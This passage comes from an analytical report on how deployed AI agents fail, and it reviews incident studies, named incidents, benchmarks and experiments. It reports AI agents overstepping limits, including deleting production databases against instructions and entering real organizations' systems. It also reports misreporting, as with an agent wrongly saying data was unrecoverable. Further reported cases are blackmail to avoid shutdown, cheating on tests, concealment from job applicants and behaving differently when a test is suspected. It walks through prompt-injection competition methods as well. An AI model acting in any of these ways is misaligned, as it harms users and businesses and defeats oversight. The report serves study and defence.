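Most events in real use involve harm at every level of autonomy (77% for semi-autonomous systems and at least 86% for the others). Disclosures and demonstrations almost never involve harm. Fully autonomous systems have a high overall share of harmful events mainly because more than half of their records come from real use, compared with 7 of 83 for assistants. When the curators reweighted the full registry to give every level the same mix of sources, the shares of harmful events were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend.

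Autonomy may still be harmful despite this result. Events in real use mostly become public because they did harm, so comparing only events from the same source would hide an effect of autonomy even if there were one. Autonomous agents may do more damage, or researchers may prefer to test assistants. The registry can't show which explanation is right, and its curators don't claim that it can.

### Whether anyone could have stopped the agent

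In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what people could see, stop or undo when an agent failed. They sorted 695 incidents from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, into 12 kinds of failure. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents. Their agreement on the kinds of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so these labels have better support than the registry's.

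In 453 of the incidents, a person was involved in everything the system did. In the other 242, the agent worked by itself between check-ins. All 12 kinds of failure appeared at both levels of autonomy, partly because the researchers developed the categories from a collection in which low autonomy was more common.

The clearest difference was in how much time people had to react. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. Even when there was time, the controls sometimes didn't work. A director at Meta watched an agent delete her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but she lost more than 200 emails before she could get to her computer and end the program. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't put them back.

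Wang and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends heavily on how the deployer sets up the agent, and that a better model may not solve the problem. The cases support this explanation of what went wrong, but they can't show how much harm a different setup would have prevented. The collection covers a decade in which agents became much more capable, and most of the high-autonomy cases are recent. Many of the others involve smart speakers, companion chatbots and other consumer products that have little to do with agents inside companies.

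### Failures that nobody notices

Many failures are harder to notice than a deleted database. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analyzed 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool and a language model. Of these, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from companies that shared reports anonymously. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept running and passed its automatic checks while producing wrong results. People took an average of 4.2 days to discover these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

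At one company, a scheduled update changed how the system indexed its documents but not how it searched them. The search tool kept returning documents, but most were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

The true delay is probably longer than 4.2 days. Paul and Nandy included only incidents that had a documented cause and either visibly affected users or alerted on-call staff, so the average leaves out failures that nobody found. Their company reports also come from a few organizations, and not every system in the study is an agent. Still, the study suggests that a company should be careful about assuming that a month without reported incidents was safe.

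### A vendor's count of failures without attackers

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports many more failures without an attacker than the registry does. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security vendor Cyera, identified 344 cases of damage by agents in companies from 7,246 public records, including 188 with no outside attacker. The most common kind of damage was deletion, with 65 cases, mostly by coding agents.

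The count has some problems. Halamish and Tokarev report 188 incidents, but their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137, which add up to 218, and they don't explain the difference. An AI model sorted the records before the researchers reviewed them. Some of the examples are complaints that individual users posted on a software site. Three supposedly separate cases each involve a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, and these could be three events or one story retold with different details. This is worth checking because the registry's curators found that almost a fifth of their own candidates were duplicates.

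Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they connect to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more incidents even if each agent were becoming safer. The count is reasonable evidence that deletion by coding agents is a recurring problem, but not that the risk per task is growing.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a company founder, was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the company's working data. It then reported that it had done so without permission.

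According to Lemkin, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but the restoration worked when he tried it. There was little argument about who was to blame. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

The freeze failed because it existed only in Lemkin's instructions. The agent still had a working connection to the live database and didn't need Lemkin's approval for each command. Separate databases would have protected the data even when the agent ignored him.

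### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

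The agent looked for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. Railway's system accepted the request without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume contained the live database, and the backups stored with it seemed to disappear too.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the rest.

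In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered all the deleted data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane agrees. The lasting loss was therefore mostly interrupted business and emergency work, although Halamish and Tokarev's later summary still lists some of the data as permanently lost.

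Crane blames Cursor for marketing safety rules that its agent ignored, and Railway for giving every token unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens, but concedes that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay there. Crane says less about the part played by PocketOS, which had left a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup of its own.

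A person could lose data in the same way. In *Postgress volume lost*, written eleven days earlier, another Railway customer, antjanlaban, described deleting the wrong volume with the same command and did not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. This supports Crane's complaint about Railway's design, since the lack of a delay was dangerous whoever sent the command. But that customer had meant to delete something, whereas nobody had asked PocketOS's agent to delete anything. The agent's decision and Railway's design therefore both contributed to the loss.

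### The outage at Amazon Web Services

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to the technology news outlets The Decoder and TechTarget. The report's anonymous sources said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees also described a second incident involving another of the company's AI tools.

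Amazon rejected this account the next day. It blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event "entirely false". A spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

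The two competing accounts of the December outage can be reconciled, since the agent's decision and its excessive access could both have contributed. In its statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment, but it did confirm that it now requires peer review for access to production systems. That safeguard would help whether an agent or a person made the bad decision.

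Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells, but the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check either version. A disputed claim like this can still end up being treated as data. Wang and colleagues describe the outage as at least the second of its kind, and Halamish and Tokarev also count two, without mentioning Amazon's denial.

### Anthropic's models in real systems

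Anthropic's cases happened during tests rather than ordinary business, but they harmed real organizations. Anthropic tests its models' cybersecurity abilities with exercises in which they try to break into a fictional company. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises.

In four incidents, models entered the systems of real organizations. One model took user data in bulk and deleted records at a company with the same name as the model's fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

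Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed a similar event. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it had made contact with two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The initial search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a fourth incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It has notified everyone affected, tightened its monitoring and improved the isolation of its tests.

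Anthropic's view of the cause changed between July and September. At first, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, it judged the behavior misaligned. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete the task. It also regretted relying on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

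Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the signs that the system was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. The model that had attacked the company with the shared name was much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. This suggests that clearer limits would have helped more with that model than with Mythos 5.

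The experiments also give a reason to be wary of the "confession" in the PocketOS case, which Crane presents as the agent's own account of which rules it broke and why. A model's explanation after the fact may not describe what led to the action, and most companies lack the means to rerun an agent many times to find out.

Anthropic is assessing its own product, although its final conclusion was less favorable than its initial one. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic expects this behavior to be unlikely in ordinary use, because the models were instructed to attack and ran without the safeguards on its commercial products. That seems plausible for attacks on strangers, but it is less reassuring about recklessness in general, because PocketOS's agent was doing routine work when it searched for a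 token that nobody had given it.

### Which incidents become public

Crane's post about PocketOS received more than 6.8 million views within days. Around the same time, another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, complained on the company's support forum that Railway's own built-in agent had deleted a production database while investigating a connection error (*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*). The post received no replies. The complaint may be mistaken, but if it is accurate, the two losses were similar and differed mainly in how many people heard about them.

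Other incidents stay hidden because the victim doesn't know or prefers not to tell anyone. The organizations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed, and silent failures can go undetected for days. Halamish and Tokarev expect leaks and excessive permissions to be especially underreported, because a company can quietly fix them if they cause no visible damage. They sell products for these problems, which gives them a reason to believe that many cases go unreported, but their argument is sound. The large number of deletions in their count may therefore partly reflect how hard a deletion is to hide.

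The collections also miss incidents that are already public. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one repository and 16 in the other, but only six appeared in both. They then checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in their study. If the rest were similar, the search missed more than 200 relevant records. English-language sources dominate both their collection and the registry, and neither contains much about safeguards that worked, because people seldom report accidents that were prevented.

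Some errors inflate incident counts instead. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organization's incident monitor, has a summary written by AI. It describes a general trend of agents speeding up cyberattacks, but the monitor labels this an incident with realized harm. The registry's curators would have required a particular event or vulnerability, supported by a quotation. Adding up entries from different collections would mix these standards.

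Public records are also a weak source on what happened after an incident. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied reported responses to AI incidents, using one media article for each of 9,705 entries. They found enough denials and evasions to give these their own category. They didn't check whether companies made the fixes they announced or whether those fixes worked. A single article can also miss a later correction, such as Railway's recovery of the PocketOS data.

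Wang and colleagues list details that the public repositories leave out: how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. A company can log all of these for its own agents, along with the near misses and blocked actions that never reach the press.

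## What experiments show

Unlike people who collect incident reports, researchers who run experiments know how many tasks went well, because they count every run. But they also choose the tasks, which affects how often the agent meets something difficult, and a company's own work may be much easier or harder than the test.

### Doing the work and keeping to the rules

Many tests put an agent in simulated office software and check what it has done at the end. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 555 tasks in customer-management software, which their employer, Salesforce, sells. In each task, a language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes invented records. Depending on the task, a program checks whether the agent took the right actions in the right order, left the records in the right state, and avoided anything off limits. A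 second model judges the agent's replies. The agent succeeds only if it passes every check for that task.

The 16 systems had success rates from 64% to 84%, with the best eight within three percentage points of each other. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56%. In one run, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, its actions and their order were all fine, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155. In total, 650 runs passed the check on the agent's replies but failed overall. A company that reviews only what its agents tell customers would miss failures like these.

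Some tasks included explicit prohibitions, such as not using another customer's account details. Agents respected these in 91% of runs but completed the whole task correctly in only 67%, so in roughly a quarter of runs they broke no rule but still got the work wrong. Banerjee and colleagues counted forbidden actions that an agent attempted even when the software refused them, so rule-breaking did less damage than the other 9% suggests.

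Banerjee and colleagues also ran the full set of tasks three times. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded in 86% of runs on average and completed 78% of the tasks all three times. If it had failed at random, it would have completed only about 63% of the tasks all three times, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. This helps a company, which can look for the tasks its agent tends to fail and give them to someone else.

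*BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of longer business tasks, found lower success rates. It separately scores whether the agent reached the goal, followed the required process and left protected things alone. Claude Opus 5 did all three in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61%. GPT-6 Sol's rate fell to 40% when it had to succeed three times. Every model did better at leaving protected things alone than at following the process.

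The kind of failure matters more to a company than the success rate. Claude Opus 5 failed 18 of its 50 runs, but it broke a process or protection requirement in only two of them and didn't reach the goal in the other 16. An employee can finish an incomplete task if somebody notices that it is incomplete. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, broke a requirement in 125 of 150 runs and completed no task properly. A company that picks a small model to save money could face a different type of risk as well as more failures.

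### Tests that tempt the agent to misbehave

Ordinary tasks give an agent few reasons to do anything seriously wrong, so Sadon and colleagues put something in each of their 41 tasks that could lead an agent into misconduct, such as the rejected patient note and the customer's false claim of a 20% credit described earlier. They ran 19 models three times on each task, a total of 2,337 runs. Every model committed violations. The four best, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, committed violations in 22% to 24% of the runs they answered, and the differences between them were too small to rank them.

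Some tasks have a "safe twin", a version that looks the same but where the suspicious action is legitimate. In the twin of the credit task, the company's staff did approve the credit, and an issue linked to the support ticket confirms it. Without the twins, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss any credit, which would make it useless for customer support. An agent has to look at the linked issue to do well on both versions.

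The 22% to 24% is consistent with the much lower 9% in the Salesforce test. Sadon and colleagues put a trap in every task, so their figure estimates how often an agent goes wrong once it has met one. Most of a company's support tickets presumably contain no trap.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and models from several other developers did so at similar rates. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

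Anthropic's experiment shows that some models could work out a harmful plan from ordinary company emails and carry it out without any attacker suggesting it. The 96% isn't an estimate of how often an office agent would blackmail anyone, because Anthropic built the scenario to leave the model few other ways of protecting itself. The newer models that Sadon and colleagues tested misbehaved less often, but they also had less incentive to, so the two results can't show whether models have improved.

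### Prompt-injection competitions

Researchers can write their own prompt injections, but competitions that pay people to break the agents better imitate real attackers, who keep trying until something works. The largest recent one with published results is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's AI standards center (CAISI) and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

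Each participant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read while doing a legitimate job, such as an email, a web page or a comment in some code. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and usually hide this from the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent sorting a user's email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary, so the user would miss the deadline.

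Every model failed against some attacks. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used business tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

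Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound, because the participants had advantages that most attackers lack. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, whereas a fraudster who emails an invoice to a company usually has neither advantage.

The attack success rates understate the risk to a company in one respect, because an attack generally counted as successful only if the agent also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but did not meet the concealment requirement in roughly half of those. If an agent pays a fraudster and later mentions the payment, the company has still lost the money, although it may have a better chance of recovering it.

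A low success rate per attempt also offers limited protection from someone who can keep trying. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. In practice, the chance varied by scenario. People broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and never managed it in the other 24, despite about 12,000 attempts in total. An attacker might therefore fail against one company's agent and succeed repeatedly against another's. Changing the model doesn't necessarily help, since attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

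Comparing competitions is difficult because they calculate success differently. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an average success rate of 12.7% in an earlier contest, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models. The rate in the later contest was 3.2%. But the earlier contest had about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, so the 12.7% must use a different base. In the later contest, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of the submissions succeeded. The drop from 12.7% to 3.2% therefore doesn't show that agents became much safer.

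The published rates are also for models that developers have since replaced. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model resisted these old attacks much better, but people who could adapt their attacks to it would probably succeed more often.

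### Agents that copy each other

Companies increasingly have agents build on one another's work, for example by reading the same code repository. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied whether reward hacking spreads among such agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session in each round as one agent. He wrote down the design, sample size and predictions before each experiment, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

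The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code tailored to them. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem. Agents that cheated wrote code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

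When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four and 16, with a shared file that showed each teammate's submission from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Cheating also began without an example to copy. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. After he gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and after he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. The sentence only described a way that many companies check code. It didn't cancel the rule against cheating, but many agents acted as if it had.

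The effect varied by model. The table gives the share of agents that cheated, depending on how many accepted cheats they could see.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it was shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. These results may not hold for other tasks or other Claude models. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

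Agents may copy a cheat because they take its acceptance as permission. They often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when they saw a note that an audit had reversed it. Most still copied the cheat, which suggests that they also learned a method from it. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the teammate's code showed them one that passed. In another experiment that supports this, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated.

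Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. He planted one persistent cheater in each network, and the system didn't label any work as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the final share of agents that cheated to 12%. But in smaller teams, most agents ignored a warning once the system had accepted a cheat.

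Cheating didn't always carry over to the next problem. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that baseline. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Starting a new conversation for each task might therefore prevent some of the copying.

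These results matter for how a company estimates its total risk. Suppose it has 256 agents that each cheat 7% of the time. If they work separately, it can expect about 18 cheats. If they all see one accepted cheat and respond as Vaid's teams did, it can expect about 240. The first figure comes from testing one agent and multiplying, which works only if the agents fail independently. Agents that share a record can fail together, so a company could have a low average rate of cheating and still have days when many of its agents cheat at once.

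The experiments have important limits. Most of the agents, about 16,000, were GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the table that cheated most readily. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent couldn't pass, which gives agents an unusually strong reason to cheat. Nobody knows yet whether agents that process invoices would copy a colleague's improper payment.

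### Agents that run real businesses

A few experiments have let an agent deal with real customers and suppliers for months. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has run several. It says the purpose of its agent-run vending machines is to find safety problems before they cause widespread harm (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025).

In one trial, Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The store has made sales but no profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected a profit.

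Many of Luna's mistakes cost little. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront in San Francisco. The day after opening, it lost the staff schedule and had to email everyone to ask who could come in. It also interviewed job applicants by phone and didn't always tell them it was an AI unless they asked, because it thought telling them would put good candidates off. This was a deliberate choice, and it affected the applicants.

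Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. A simulation that starts each task with fresh records would probably not reveal this problem, because it took months to develop.

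The dismissal also makes it hard to say how independently Luna runs the shop. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes its shops and cafés as having zero human "decision-makers", but people prompted the decision to dismiss and then approved it. Andon Labs also employs the staff itself, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on the agent. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the trial can't show what would happen to workers without it.

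According to an outside account, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, visited the shop in June 2026 and tried to buy something. Luna was offline, and nobody had authorized the employee on duty to take payment. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, but it sometimes didn't reply, and the payment links it sent didn't work. Their two mugs arrived broken. The loss to the shop was tiny, but for those two weeks it couldn't complete a simple sale.

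Andon Labs had similar results at a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that within a few weeks of opening in mid-April, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its starting budget left. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

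An earlier trial suggests that some of these problems can be fixed. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. According to The Next Web, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. With a newer model, customer records and better inventory tools, it mostly stopped losing money but remained worryingly naive about contracts and impostors. Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, so it's unclear which of them helped.

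These trials are more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for measuring how often they occur. Each business is a single case, and Andon Labs mostly chooses which events to report. People who visit a famous AI-run shop may also behave differently from ordinary customers, and some of Anthropic's employees were clearly requesting tungsten for fun.

### What the tests leave out

*MiniCorp* (2026), a proposal for a more complete simulated company, criticizes most workplace tests for reducing the company to a single task. TheAgentCompany, a well-known test from 2024, gave agents functioning office software and scripted colleagues, but most later tests still end when the task does. An agent that enters the wrong delivery date therefore never has to deal with the customer who calls about it a week later. Short tasks make results easier to compare, but they miss failures that take time to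 appear, like Luna's forgotten policy.

Tests can also miss whole categories of failure. The curators of *The Agent Incident Registry* compared their records with InjecAgent, a widely used prompt-injection test from 2024. It has 1,054 cases, made by combining 17 ordinary tools with 62 attacks. The registry divides the places where agents fail into 12 types, or "attack surfaces". InjecAgent's cases fit only three:

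| Type of system | InjecAgent cases |
| --- | --- |
| Office assistants | 434 |
| Browser agents | 434 |
| Coding agents | 186 |
| The other nine types, including agents' memory, plug-ins and groups of agents | 0 |

All 1,054 InjecAgent cases also begin with an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, and InjecAgent can't reproduce any of them. An agent could get a perfect score on InjecAgent and still delete a live database during a routine clean-up. To test for such failures, the registry's curators suggest changing the agent's workload, its permissions and the state of the systems around it, without adding any hostile text.

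InjecAgent was built only to test prompt injection, so a company that relies on it alone would miss failures that happen without an attacker. Newer tests by Banerjee and colleagues and by Sadon and colleagues include such failures. The registry's curators warn against using its record counts to decide what to test first. A company would do better to list the systems its own agent can reach and check whether any test covers them.

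### Models that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. In one version of Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It blackmailed an executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. If the model's stated belief affected its behavior, a test that looks artificial could make the model seem much safer than it is.

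But suspicion can also make behavior worse. In the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, Anthropic's models broke into real companies after writing that they were in a simulation. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation might be more careful because it believes someone is watching, or more reckless because it believes nobody can get hurt. A company therefore can't correct for this by assuming that real behavior will always be worse than test behavior.

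More realistic tests should be harder for agents to recognize as tests. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) describe the fictional company that Sadon and colleagues used, whose records match across simulated versions of Salesforce, Slack and other products. They generated 23 such companies, and an automated detector didn't flag any of the records as synthetic. The records are therefore less likely to reveal the test, but an agent could still become suspicious of the tasks, because real employees seldom find a tempting opportunity for misconduct in every request.

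### Turning a test rate into a company's own rate

To use a test result, a company needs to know how often its agent meets the situation in the test. The failure rate in use is then roughly:

failure rate = Σ (share of tasks of each kind × failure rate on that kind)

Suppose a support agent handles 10,000 requests a month and commits a violation in 23% of those that contain a trap, about the rate of the best models in Sadon and colleagues' test. At this same rate, the company can expect about 12 such violations a month if one request in 200 contains a trap, and 115 if one in 20 does.

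The 23% may also be wrong for that company. Banerjee and colleagues note that the same model can behave differently with different tools or instructions. The company would need to rerun at least part of the test with its own harness, and again after changing the model. The share of traps is also unstable, because attackers will send more if they find that traps work.

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of the 84 runs where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. If those runs were independent, a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5% would still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger because Vaid repeated a small set of problems, so the runs were not fully independent. Showing that a failure happens in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and many of the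 failures that worry companies most should be rarer than that.

Few of these tests weight failures by how much damage they would cause. An agent can lose one point for telling a customer the wrong opening hours and the same one point for sending money to a fraudster.

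## What usage data and company surveys show

Experiments show how often agents fail on tasks that researchers chose. To find out how often its own agents fail in ordinary work, a company has to divide the number of failures by a measure of exposure, such as the number of payments the agents made.

### Choosing a measure of exposure

A company could measure exposure by tasks, tool calls, irreversible actions or money moved, and the choice can change which of two agents looks safer. In an invented example, a refund agent pays 10,000 refunds of $50 each in a month, using five tool calls per refund, and gets 20 wrong. A purchasing agent handles 2,000 requests with 100 tool calls each, places 1,000 orders of $5,000 each, and gets ten orders wrong. The example assumes that nobody can reverse a refund or an order and that the company loses the full amount of each mistake.

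| Measure | Refund agent | Purchasing agent | Which looks safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 5 | Refund agent |
| Failures per 100,000 tool calls | 40 | 5 | Purchasing agent |
| Failures per 1,000 irreversible actions | 2 | 10 | Refund agent |
| Failures per $1 million moved | 40 | 2 | Purchasing agent |
| Dollars lost per $1,000 moved | $2 | $10 | Refund agent |

Counting failures per tool call makes the purchasing agent look better because it makes many calls, and most only look something up. An agent could appear to improve on this measure just by taking more steps to do the same job. Counting failures per million dollars also makes the purchasing agent look better because its orders are large, even though a wrong order costs 100 times as much as a wrong refund.

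For wrong payments, the best measures are probably the number of irreversible actions and the dollars lost. Exposure to prompt injection is better measured by the number of outside messages and documents an agent reads, and exposure to leaks by the number of confidential records it opens.

Exposure can also be measured in time. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of running without failure for a given period in a given environment. This works for an agent that is always busy, but an agent that waits for requests all night adds hours of exposure without doing anything.

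### How long agents work alone

Anthropic can observe agents in use because many companies run theirs on its models. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the interface that other companies' software uses to reach those models, and on sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The tool calls come from thousands of customers, but the researchers could see each call only in isolation. They could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, but it is a single product that people use mostly for programming.

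Claude Code worked alone for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest stretches grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat as new users arrived and people returned from holiday. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model, which suggests to Anthropic that earlier models could already have worked alone for longer than people let them.

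How long an agent runs is only a rough guide to how much it can do before anyone checks it. A faster model does more in the same time, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds.

Pan and colleagues asked people who build agents how many steps their agents take before a person intervenes. They received 306 survey responses and analyzed the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Teams usually set these limits deliberately. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of work in advance, and one team's agent could diagnose faults and write reports but couldn't change the live system.

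Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and events about agents, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Companies that sell agents, including Amazon, Google and IBM, also supported the work with gifts. Data collection ended in November 2025, and newer models can manage much longer tasks, so the share of agents limited this tightly may have fallen since.

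Short turns can still add up to many hours. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### How often people intervene

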